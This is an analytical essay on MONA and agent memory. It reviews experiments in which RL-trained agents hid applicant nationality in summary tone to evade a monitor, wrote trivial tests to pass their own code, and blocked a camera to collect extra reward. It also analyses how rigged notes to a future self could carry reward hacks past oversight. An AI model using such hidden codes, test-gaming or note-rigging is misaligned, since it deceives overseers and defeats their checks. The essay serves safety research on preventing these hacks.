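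This experiment is the clearest evidence that cutting credit at the step boundary stops an agent from learning to pass itself a hidden message. It doesn't show that an overseer's approval would train an agent that already leaks to stop. The only reward for writing a summary was the monitor's penalty, which was almost always close to zero, so no summary scored much better than another. MONA therefore provided little training signal for the writing step, which presumably stayed close to its original behavior.

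### Does the note work for other readers?

A biased summary might sway any reader, or it might contain a signal that only the agent has learned to interpret. To separate these possibilities, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. They subtracted its reward from the agent's own and divided the difference by the agent's reward. The result, which they call the learned decision advantage, measures how much of the agent's reward depends on the agent reading its own summary.

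For ordinary RL the advantage started low and rose during training. At first, the agent wrote summaries that an untrained reader would fall for, which took little coordination between the two steps. Later it found a better strategy, in which its own reading step recovered nationality more accurately while the frozen reader did worse. Farquhar and colleagues regard only the later strategy as a truly multi-step hack. MONA blocks both, because in either case the payoff arrives in the second step and never reaches the summary. (It returns if the overseer bases its approval on a frozen reader's decisions.)

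The MONA agent's advantage was about 50%, roughly the same as ordinary RL's final advantage, although the MONA agent was not hiding anything. If the agent earned about 0.4, the frozen reader earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, which means the agent decided correctly about 70% of the time and the reader about 60%. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and then learned in the second step how to weigh the facts in them. A high advantage can therefore come from either a private code or ordinary skill at the task, and distinguishing them requires a test such as the nationality swap.

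This is a problem for developers who want to check an agent's notes. They could give the notes to a second model and watch how it behaves, but that would expose the early strategy better than the later one, which training reaches if it continues for long enough.

### Test-driven Development: tests as the message

In Test-driven Development, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it, which serve as both a note to its later self and the standard for grading its code. In the second step, it sees the problem and its tests and writes code. The reward for the code is the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. A fixed language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it is not instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem.

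The ordinary RL agent learned to exploit this gap over several hundred training steps. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary RL agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary RL agent settled on code that returned a constant.

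The scoring encouraged the hack. Farquhar and colleagues gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the code score, so under ordinary RL the agent risked little by writing poor tests and could gain a lot on the code. The length penalty of 0.002 points per character also favored the hack, because returning the list unsorted earned 0.016 more than sorting it.

Across ten runs of each method, the agents trained with ordinary RL achieved higher measured reward, but the agents trained with MONA wrote better code, as judged by thorough tests that neither group saw during training.

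It is less clear why the MONA agent did not drift towards trivial tests anyway. The scoring instructions award a full point for each valid and correct test and average the points, so under them ten copies of a correct test should get a perfect score. Ambitious tests are riskier because the agent can get the expected answer wrong, as it did in one of its whole-sentence tests. Filan pointed out in his interview with Lindner that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner's best guess was that the scoring model had an unstated preference for more comprehensive tests, like the faint preference he expects of human overseers. But the team never ran a version in which only correctness counts, so nobody knows how much the result depends on that preference.

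### Camera Dropbox: a moved box

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses no language model or text. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. The moved box is persistent state that changes which rewards are available later, though it carries no message.

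Episodes here can last up to 50 steps, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary the optimization horizon from one step to the full episode. They trained a policy to push in a single box and set the approval equal to the reward this policy could expect from the agent's new position. A policy that will stop after one box gains nothing from blocking the camera, so the detour only uses up moves.

With a horizon of one, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and then from most positions. According to Lindner, the horizon at which the hack appears depends on how many steps separate the preparation from the reward. In a version where the agent had to use up to three boxes to block the camera, the hack appeared only at longer horizons.

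An agent that looks only one step ahead depends entirely on the quality of the approval. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent often failed to complete the task unless they lengthened the horizon. Usually, some range of horizons was still long enough for the agent to correct the overseer's mistakes but too short for it to find the hack. Lindner told Filan that this tolerance for noise surprised him. He also said that random errors are a mild test, because a systematic bias could by chance reward preparations for a hack.

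For an agent with notes, the distance that matters is between writing a note and getting the reward from it. A horizon of three sessions would give the agent credit for a rigged note that raises its reward in the next session, but not for one that does so in the tenth. In the grid, a more complicated hack takes longer, so a longer horizon can still be safe. This doesn't hold for notes, because an agent can write an elaborate plan in one session and carry it out in the next. That is a reason to keep the horizon at one for notes, even where a longer one seems safe for other actions.

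### How much depends on the model's starting habits

MONA could look effective in these experiments simply because the model rarely tries the hack. Training can reinforce only what an agent does, and several of the results show that a model's initial behavior strongly affects what it learns.

In one run of Loan Application, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary RL agent still hid nationality in the tone of the summary instead of mentioning it. The likely explanation is that Gemini already avoided discussing an applicant's nationality before this training, so it almost never came across the easy reward. The hidden code was therefore the easiest route to a correct decision for a model reluctant to mention nationality, rather than a response to being watched.

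*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, found the same pattern in a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, without a monitor. The correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. The researchers then took answers whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again with its old reasoning in place. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The model could still read the application, but it mostly relied on the slanted reasoning it had already written.

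The Qwen model wrote its reasoning and its decision in a single response, so MONA would stop rewarding the slanted reasoning only if the developer treated the two as separate steps.

Gemini was already so good at the coding task that training could hardly improve it, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer who writes incorrect solutions. They think this subtly changed what the agent explored. In early versions of the task, the model attempted reward hacking so rarely that ordinary RL also produced a safe policy. In the final version, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that agents tried multi-step hacks during training under both ordinary RL and MONA, but only the agents trained with ordinary RL learned them.

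The strongest reply to the worry about habits comes from Camera Dropbox. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neural network and a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and again ordinary RL learned to block the camera while MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this contrast from the released results. Farquhar and colleagues then started MONA from a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it had needed from scratch. Reluctance to explore cannot explain this result, because the agent was already hacking when training began.

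However, the approval in that test came from an ideal policy and consistently scored the detour lower. An overseer that can barely tell good notes from rigged ones would give a much weaker training signal against the rigged ones. Nobody has reported the same test with a language model that already leaves rigged notes for itself. Such a model is a realistic starting point, since a developer might add MONA only after noticing that ordinary RL had gone wrong.

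### Why the reader still learns to exploit the note

In the two language-model tasks, the reading step is the last step of the episode. No reward comes after it, so ordinary RL and MONA both credit it with only its own reward. The two methods therefore train the reader identically for any given note, and differ only in how they train the writer.

Filan and Lindner discussed this asymmetry between hiding and decoding nationality in Loan Application. Both are difficult to learn. Hiding nationality in a summary earns nothing in the first step and is useful only in the second, so MONA never reinforces it, whereas decoding it earns an immediate reward. Filan therefore worried about accidental leaks that the agent could learn to decode, such as a writer being slightly more likely to use dragon-related words when the applicant is Welsh.

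The MONA agent in the experiment did not learn to use any such leak. Lindner's guess was that the training or the model was too weak to find one, but a simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose the summary contains a single accidental cue that matches the applicant's nationality with probability $q$, independently of their cash flow. When the cue and the cash flow disagree, the best the reader can do is follow whichever is more reliable, so its accuracy is

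$$\max(0.7,\;q)$$

A cue that is right 60% of the time, or even 69%, doesn't help the reader, because decoding it is useful only once it is more accurate than cash flow.

Several weak cues together can raise the reader's reward much sooner. If a summary contains three independent cues that are each right 60% of the time, the reader gains by overruling the cash flow whenever all three contradict it. The probability that all three contradict it and are right is $0.6^3\times 0.3\approx 0.065$, and the probability that all three contradict it and are wrong is $0.4^3\times 0.7\approx 0.045$. Accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 72%, and the average reward from 0.40 to 0.44. With 25 such cues, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time.

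A lasting memory could supply those cues. If an agent writes a note about the same customer every week, each note may leak very little, but a later session can read them all at once. The same writer's habits would shape every note, so their errors would not be fully independent and combining them would help less than if they were. Even so, fifty notes together could leak enough information to be worth decoding, even if a single note would not.

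Filan suggested that accidental leaks should be rare because a short summary of a long document cannot depend on every detail of it. But MONA gives the writer no credit for the summary's later use, so it removes the incentive to include what the reader needs along with the incentive to smuggle in what the reader should not have. Filan asked why the agent's summaries were nevertheless good enough for it to reach 0.4. Lindner explained that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He expected worse results with long applications and short summaries, which is the situation an agent with a limited notes file faces. To address this, the overseer could also judge whether the summary contains all the relevant information, which Lindner thought would help without encouraging a hidden code.

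The asymmetry also means that an agent trained with MONA would exploit a rigged note left by a user, another program or an earlier model as readily as any other agent. In the coding task, for example, the second step earns full marks for code that passes weak tests, regardless of who wrote the tests or why.

### Set-ups found by accident

Because the later self uses whatever it finds, MONA's protection depends on how often a note sets up a hack by accident. In a mild example from the coding task, the model's tests before any training were usually correct but somewhat narrow, which let incomplete code pass. The MONA agent's code kept improving despite such accidents.

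Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be rare but could not prove it. Ruling them out requires an assumption about the world, such as that a random policy would rarely start a hack. Lindner said the team never found assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that the reward at each step depends only on the reward just before it, so that a good start seldom leads to a bad end. Notes fit that assumption poorly, because a line in a file can have no effect for months and then determine what happens in a single session.

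A memory that is never cleared also gives each accident more chances to do damage. Suppose that an agent writes one note per session, and that each note has a probability $p$ of accidentally setting up a hack, independently of the others. After $N$ sessions the memory contains at least one such note with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each note disappears after the next session reads it, sessions are expected to encounter a set-up $p(N-1)$ times in total. If the notes stay and every later session reads all of them, the expected total is $pN(N-1)/2$. The results for a $p$ of one in ten thousand are as follows.

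| Sessions | Chance that a memory never cleared holds a set-up | Expected encounters if notes last one session | Expected encounters if notes are never cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 5,000 |

The value of $p$ is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. The number of set-ups in memory grows in proportion to the number of notes, and the number of encounters grows with the square of the number of notes. Hacks that need two notes add to the total, since a thousand notes form almost half a million pairs.

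An encounter doesn't always lead to a hack, because the session may have an unrelated task or the reader may not notice the opportunity. The risk also varies widely around the averages. Nine out of ten agents with a thousand notes would never encounter a set-up, while an unlucky one could encounter the same set-up hundreds of times. If training continues, this gives the reader repeated practice at exploiting it, but it also gives people more chances to spot the problem. A size limit, such as the 200 lines that Claude Code loads at the start of a session, keeps the number of loaded notes from growing indefinitely.

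However long the notes last, MONA keeps one advantage over ordinary RL, which would raise $p$ by reinforcing notes whose set-ups lead to reward within the episode. Under MONA, the overseer's preferences and the model's habits determine $p$. It could still be well above one in ten thousand if the overseer systematically favours notes that happen to be exploitable.

### From two steps to a working agent

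Both language-model tasks end after two steps. The writer has one reader, which immediately makes one decision or writes one program. Agents therefore cannot revise a note, combine it with others or pass a plan through several sessions.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a longer language-model task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. During training, the agents found several ways to exchange information, such as opening with bids of 0.01 or 0.0001 to signal how much they could afford to pay. But they never settled into stable cooperation under ordinary RL, and both methods ended with the agents bidding up to their limits. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over much longer episodes. Because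 ordinary RL did not learn the hack, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the team had started with far more realistic tasks but had to give them up because the agents of the time did not explore sensible strategies. He expected such experiments to be much easier by the time of the interview. Stronger models would be a harder test of the reading side in particular, where MONA offers no protection and Gemini 1.5 Flash may have been too weak to find the leaks.

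None of the three experiments let the agent's notes accumulate across episodes. When an episode ended, training discarded the summary or the tests, or put the boxes back on the grid, so only the agent's weights carried over to the next episode.

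## When memory outlasts the training episode

In ordinary RL, the end of an episode limits an agent's plans in two ways. Training stops counting reward, and the environment resets, so nothing the agent has set up remains. If the agent's notes survive the reset, a note can raise the reward in a later episode. The episode boundary then limits the agent's plans only as long as the note is not credited with that later reward.

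MONA's own update never credits a note for later results. But developers also choose between versions of the model, adjust its prompts and sometimes train its note-writing separately, and each of these can give that credit. How they divide the agent's work into steps determines whether writing to memory gets its own reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the agent's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is the closest formal precedent. It studies learners that can change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to do this hidden when it exists but doesn't affect what the learner does. Its tests show which training methods keep the incentive hidden.

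In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Only the previous choice persists, and the agent cannot observe it. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Training uses a discount factor of zero. The agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperation would show that later reward had influenced its training. A rigged note involves the same tradeoff as cooperation. In the earlier example, it lost 0.1 in approval and gained 0.5 in the next session.

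Let $p$ be the probability of defecting. If the last action is held fixed, raising $p$ increases the present reward at a rate of 1/2. But an agent that keeps the same $p$ from step to step also determines its own last action, and its average reward is

$$-\tfrac12p^2-p(1-p)+\tfrac12p(1-p)=-\tfrac{p}{2}$$

Defecting gives more immediate reward, but agents that cooperate get more reward on average. A policy gradient with a discount factor of zero therefore favours defecting, while a procedure that compares agents by the reward they get in circumstances they have created themselves favours cooperating.

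The experiments fit this analysis. Agents trained with the zero-discount policy gradient almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent, even though the reward and the individual updates had not changed. A parallel test with supervised learning showed the same contrast.

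One explanation is that selection can depend on reward over a longer period than the updates do. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximized the total reward over the last $T$ steps. The agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than one.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it judged each agent on a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2. A step later both defectors earn −1/2, and selection starts replacing them with cooperators.

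Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed without any selection. If both previous actions were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so its estimates mostly reflect defecting after a defection and cooperating after cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, both estimates settled at about −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time. This happened only when the agent started with an artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

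The Q-learning failure also requires that the agent cannot observe its last action. If it could, it would keep separate estimates for each row of the table, and defecting is better in both rows. An agent that reads its notes observes some of what persists, but probably not everything it has changed in a project. Policy gradients, which Farquhar and colleagues used for their language-model agents, avoid the Q-learning failure.

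These test problems are deliberately tiny. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made users' interests change faster and further, but only with more accurate recommenders. Recommenders with less than 60% accuracy caused less change with it than without it. This is weak evidence that stronger learners are more likely to find such an incentive.

### Swapping environments, and what it would mean for notes

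Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that gives up immediate reward to increase later reward in a copy therefore helps a competing learner and lowers its own chance of surviving selection.

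In the simple tests, swapping prevented every Q-learning failure and brought cooperation down to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not help in the news service, where the copies drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another.

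An agent with notes would face the same difficulty, since notes about one project are of little use in another. Swapping notes would also have to take place between rivals. If a developer compared two versions of a model, each running a hundred agents that exchanged notes only among themselves, the version that rigged its notes would also receive rigged notes and still come out ahead.

A simpler approach is to give every version the same fixed set of notes during the comparison. No version then benefits from notes it wrote, and the comparison measures only how well each version reads notes. An overseer would have to judge separately how well each one writes them.

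### Selection around the training run

Developers save versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and release the one that performs best. Suppose one checkpoint rigs 5% of its notes and another rigs 20%. As in the earlier example, the next session earns 0.5 after an honest note and 1.0 after a rigged one. Later sessions then average 0.525 for the first checkpoint and 0.600 for the second. A developer who selects on performance over several sessions picks the checkpoint that rigs more notes, even if every update during training followed MONA exactly.

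The same thing can happen to the prompt that tells an agent what to save. If a developer tries several versions and keeps the one with the highest task success, this optimizes the prompt for later results without changing the weights. An instruction to record exactly which cases the tests cover might be selected because it helps the agent write code for only those cases in later sessions. Software that scores stored notes by results has a similar effect. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a score as a reward-like signal once it affects which notes the agent gets.

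These processes differ greatly in strength. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints provides at most four bits of information ($\log_2 16=4$). That is enough to favour a habit that already varies between checkpoints, but not to build an elaborate scheme. Population-based training is more dangerous because it selects repeatedly and copies the winners' weights, so small advantages accumulate. An update that credits notes directly for later reward is stronger still, because it adjusts the probability of every word the agent wrote.

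Even a score for a single session can reflect what the agent did in earlier ones. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents in linked sessions that shared a database. In one session the user mentioned a fact and told the agent not to act on it yet, and a later session checked whether the agent could use it. In early runs, some agents issued refunds too soon, and the later sessions counted as successes because the refund was already in the database.

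The researchers changed the rule so that a session succeeds only if the required change happens during that session. Of 9,940 sessions, 22 were tests that began with the task already done, and the new rule marked them as failures. The rule stops finished work from counting again, but it would not stop a note rigged to make a later task easier, because the required change still happens in the later session.

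Other researchers now pass credit between episodes deliberately. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent attempts a task several times and writes a reflection between attempts. Training discounts reward across attempts, as ordinary RL does across steps, and rewards each reflection based on how well the next attempt goes. *MAGE* (2026) trains on the reward of the final attempt and carries the reflections forward, while *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) resets the environment but keeps the whole transcript. These methods aim to make agents explore early and use what they find, but they also turn the incentive that Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden into a training objective. A reflection that sets up a reward hack in a later attempt would also earn credit.

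### How developers train an agent to write memories

Most reinforcement learning for memory rewards what a model writes to memory according to the results. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents too long for its context. The model reads 5,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and overwrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each passage. After the last passage, it answers using only the question and the memory. The model handles each passage in a separate conversation, so only the memory carries information from one to the next.

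For every question, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts. Attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The credit for token $t$ in conversation $j$ of that attempt is

$$\hat A_{i,j,t}=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}R_k$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $j$ or $t$, so every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same credit. If one attempt in four succeeds, every memory update in that attempt receives +0.75, and every update in the other attempts receives −0.25. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long, or about a dozen passages, so the first update receives credit for an answer given a dozen conversations later.

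This works well. The smaller of the two trained models answered 81% of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% with 3.5 million, whereas the untrained model of the same size fell from 52% to under 2% by 896,000 tokens. Rewarding correct answers to factual questions also leaves little room for reward hacking. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent whose later reward is easier to exploit, such as a coding agent that grades its work with its own tests.

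Under MONA, a judge would score each memory update after reading the question, the passage and the new memory, without knowing the final answer that the model gave. The credit would become

$$\hat A_{i,j,t}=r_{i,j}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}r_{k,j}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the score for update $j$ in attempt $i$. The model would learn to keep what the judge expects to matter. It would no longer learn from the cases in which the judge was wrong.

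*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu et al., 2025) combines both kinds of credit. Its agent reads a series of conversations and can insert, change or delete memory entries after each one. A fixed model then answers questions using the final memory. The reward for the agent's edits after each conversation has four parts, which MONA would treat differently if each conversation were a step.

| Part of the reward | What it depends on | Would MONA allow it? |
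|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The memory after the last conversation | No |
| Compactness | The length of the memory after the last conversation | No |
| Well-formed commands | The writes at that point | Yes |
| Valid content | A model's judgement of the writes at that point | Yes |

Every write in the series gets the same reward for correct answers. If two attempts at the same series score equally on everything else but get 80% and 60% of the questions right, each write in the first attempt gets 0.2 more reward than its counterpart in the second. This includes a write from the first conversation that helped only because of something the agent added in the last conversation. A developer could make the scheme compatible with MONA by deleting the first two rows, but the remaining judge checks only whether a write fits the definition of its memory type, and it would also need to predict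 whether the write will be useful.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a memory manager that adds, changes or deletes an entry, or leaves the memory alone. Right afterwards, a second, frozen model (the reader) uses the resulting memory to answer a question, and the manager earns 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Because the reader is frozen, the two models cannot develop a private code together during that stage of training. The manager still earns reward for whatever influences the reader, as in the version of Loan Application where a frozen reader supplied the approval.

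*Memory-R1* also gives a rough idea of how much outcome credit helps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best comparison system without training scored 30.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Training the model to imitate the memory operations and answers of GPT-5, a stronger model, gave a score of 42.8. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scored 45.0 with one algorithm and 41.1 with another. Imitation alone achieved most of the gain, but it depends on a stronger model that already writes good notes. That model's own training may have credited notes for their results.

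Later systems mostly keep outcome credit and try to distribute it better. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) adds a reward for how much more of the correct answer the memory contains after each update, and *TRUSTMEM* (2026) adds a verifier's judgement of each change. In *Mem-T* (2026), hundreds of steps may pass between a write and any reward, so the training identifies entries that contributed to successful answers and trains the model to reproduce the writes behind them. This training imitates successful episodes, and MONA's one-step update cannot undo that imitation if a developer uses both methods.

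*DeltaMem* (2026) comes closer to MONA. After each session, it compares the new memory with a generated reference memory, and this comparison makes up 80% of the reward. The rest depends on the format of the agent's work and on whether the agent recalls the right existing entries. Later sessions do not affect the reward, provided that their results are not used to generate the reference.

Most of this research tries to carry credit from later outcomes back to earlier memory decisions, which MONA is designed to prevent. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, lists attributing final outcomes to long series of memory decisions as a fundamental unsolved problem. Yan and colleagues designed Memory-R2 partly because earlier methods did not address credit across sessions, and *MemQ* (2026) passes credit from a note back to the older notes that helped create it. Better solutions would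 make memory more useful but also make it easier to train an agent to rig its notes. A developer who adds MONA to an agent with an already trained memory system should therefore check how that system learned to write notes.

### Why learning to write needs credit over time

There is a good reason to prefer outcome credit, and it was visible in small problems long before language models. Peshkin and colleagues set a problem in which a cart cannot see whether it is loaded. The solution is to set the memory bit at the unloading point and clear it at the loading point. Neither action is rewarded by itself; the only reward comes at the end of the round trip, which takes at least nine steps in the version with five locations.

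With an optimization horizon of one, training would reinforce only the last move. Setting the bit and clearing it would both receive zero reward, so the cart would never learn which to do. In the harder versions, Peshkin and colleagues got the best results by crediting each action with all the reward that followed it in the trial. They explain that shorter methods struggle because they estimate an action's value from the next situation, but the cart cannot tell some situations apart, and the value of those situations depends on how the cart has been using its memory.

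Full credit was not enough in a variant with two loading points, where the cart was punished for loading at the wrong one. Assigning equal blame to every action in the trial failed to produce a stable, good policy, while assigning more blame to unusual actions came close to the best possible policy. Learning to write to memory therefore takes both a long horizon and a way to identify the action responsible for the outcome.

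MONA can still solve the cart problem if the overseer knows the solution and approves of setting the bit at the right place. The cost appears when nobody knows in advance what is worth recording. In their work on security monitoring, Wang and colleagues describe a memory that drops the early signs of an attack because they have no bearing on the current decision, although they become important several turns later. Their remedy gives memory $m_t$ the credit

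$$R(m_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the monitor's decision at turn $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. MONA would keep only the term for the present turn and ask an overseer to estimate the rest. An overseer who knows how attacks develop could do that, but would miss a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

### Choosing the horizon

M-step myopia is a compromise between these positions. Indexed so that $M=1$ gives MONA, the objective is to maximize

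$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))\;+\;r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},\pi(s_{i+M-1}))\Big]$$

If each session is a step, even a horizon of $M=2$ rewards the agent for writing a rigged note that raises its reward in the next session. The longer horizons that were safe in Camera Dropbox would therefore not be safe for notes.

A longer horizon can also give the agent an incentive to write notes that help it win approval later, such as a list of phrases the overseer has liked. At $M=2$, the forecast that counts towards a note is the one the overseer makes in the following session, so the agent can earn credit for a note that helps it win approval then. At $M=1$, each note earns only the approval given to that note, so the agent has no such incentive.

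Discounting is a poor substitute for a strict limit. Take the honest note that earns 0.8 and then 0.5, and the rigged one that earns 0.7 and then 1.0. If the second reward arrives $k$ sessions later, ordinary RL favours the rigged note whenever

$$0.5\,\gamma^{k}>0.1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad\gamma^{k}>0.2$$

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per session still favours rigging when the gain is 15 sessions away, and one with a factor of 0.99 still favours it at 160 sessions. Preventing rigging when the gain comes in the next session would require a factor of 0.2 or less, which would remove most of the benefit of looking ahead.

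### What counts as one step in a long session

The horizon is measured in steps, so its meaning depends on how much work each step contains. Lindner advised limiting the harm a step can do. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend keeping each step small enough for the designers to evaluate accurately. They add that this limit on step size may severely constrain a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody can be sure how short its steps would have to be.

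A four-hour coding session might end with an update to the notes file. If MONA treats the whole session as one step, the note still gets no credit for its effect on later sessions. But it also has no reward of its own and shares the reward for the session, so training reinforces a careless note after a success and discourages a careful record of a failure.

The overseer's opinion of the note may also have too little effect on the score for the agent to learn from it. Suppose a better note raises the whole session's score by 0.01, and session scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Training would need about $2\times(0.3/0.01)^2=1{,}800$ sessions with each kind of note before the difference in average scores was as large as its standard error. If the overseer scored the note separately, and the better one gained 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two sessions with each kind would be enough.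 Treating the final update as a separate step therefore makes approval much more effective.

Notes that the agent writes and reads during the same session raise a different problem. Opening a file brings a response from the environment, so writing a note and reading it are separate steps unless the designer bundles them. Bundling turns a scheme that depends on the note into a single-step hack. The designer could keep the advantages of longer steps by making new notes unreadable until the current step ends, though the agent could still hold a plan in its context.

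A designer might also use different horizons for different actions within the session. A code edit could receive credit for tests that pass an hour later, while a note would be rewarded only through the approval it receives. This would preserve much of what ordinary RL can teach about programming. However, the agent could put the note's message in a code comment, which would receive credit for later results.

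Some memory systems set the boundaries between episodes themselves instead of leaving this to the designer. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), a classifier uses the conversation to determine when one episode ends and the next begins, which sets how far back feedback reaches. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent itself learns when to end an episode, which it does by saving its progress to memory and starting with a fresh context. Every episode then receives the reward for the whole task.

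If MONA used such saves as its step boundaries, the agent would control how much reward counted towards each action. It could delay saving until it had prepared a hack and carried it out. Training would reinforce the delay whenever it raised the reward for that step, so the designer should set the step boundaries independently of the agent, for example after a fixed number of tool calls.

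## What the overseer can judge when it approves a note

The second premise of the argument for MONA is that a note's reward does not depend on how later sessions use it. The overseer still has to forecast that use to tell useful notes from useless ones, and some forecasting methods are very close to looking at the actual result.

### Six ways to approve the same note

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Suppose the coding agent writes weak tests that cover only three inputs and saves a rigged note listing those inputs, so the next session can write code that works only for them. The table applies each construction to that note.

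| Source of approval | What the overseer does with the note | What the rigged note earns |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Plans how it would write the code itself, and asks whether the note would help | Little, since an overseer who means to write the whole feature has little use for it |
| The overseer's forecast | Estimates how much the note will help the agent, without watching the agent use it | Little, unless the overseer sees a good reason for it |
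| A stronger predictor | Gets the estimate from a research team or a prediction market | A lot, if the predictor sees that the note will raise the score |
| The overseer's own attempt | Opens the note, writes the code and uses the resulting score | A lot, if the note misleads the overseer into writing narrow code |
| A simulation with the agent | Lets the agent write the code in a simulator and scores the result | A lot, unless the hack relies on something the simulator lacks |
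| The real outcome | Waits for the next session and repeats ordinary RL's calculation | The same credit as under ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues think the first construction is probably too conservative, because the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Under it, the overseer would give no credit for an index of 4,000 functions that the agent can take in at a glance but a person cannot. Under the second, the overseer would give credit for the index as long as they understood why the agent might want it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

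A prediction market, where people bet on an outcome, can lead the overseer to approve a note without learning why it works. If traders bet on the next session's test score, some may realize that a note listing the tested inputs will raise it. Their bets push up the price, and the overseer approves the note. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same failure for loan decisions, where traders could spot the hidden nationality and bet accordingly. A research team that has to explain its forecast would be safer, although the overseer then has to trust the explanation.

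Asking the agent itself to explain the note before the overseer scores it is also compatible with MONA. This gives the overseer more information, but it also gives the agent another chance to mislead, which makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

The order of the six is mostly conjecture. Farquhar and colleagues expect more dependence on outcomes to raise measured reward and reduce safety, but they left testing the whole range to others. Apart from ordinary RL, they tried two of the six on language models, the overseer's forecast and a version of the overseer's own attempt.

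### Testing a note on a frozen copy

The second of these experiments used Loan Application, in which the agent summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a frozen model, letting that model make the loan decision, and using the reward for the decision as approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, and its own later decision had no effect on the summary's reward.

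The hack still came back, as the agent quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model. Changing the nationality on the application showed that nationality was influencing the loan decisions. The hack did not return when a language model rated the summaries without seeing any decision.

Freezing the reader prevents it from developing a private code with the agent, but the agent can still discover what already sways the reader. So an overseer who tests a note by running a copy of the agent on it creates a new causal path from the note, through the copy's behaviour, to the approval. The real next session is not on that path, but it will probably respond to the note similarly.

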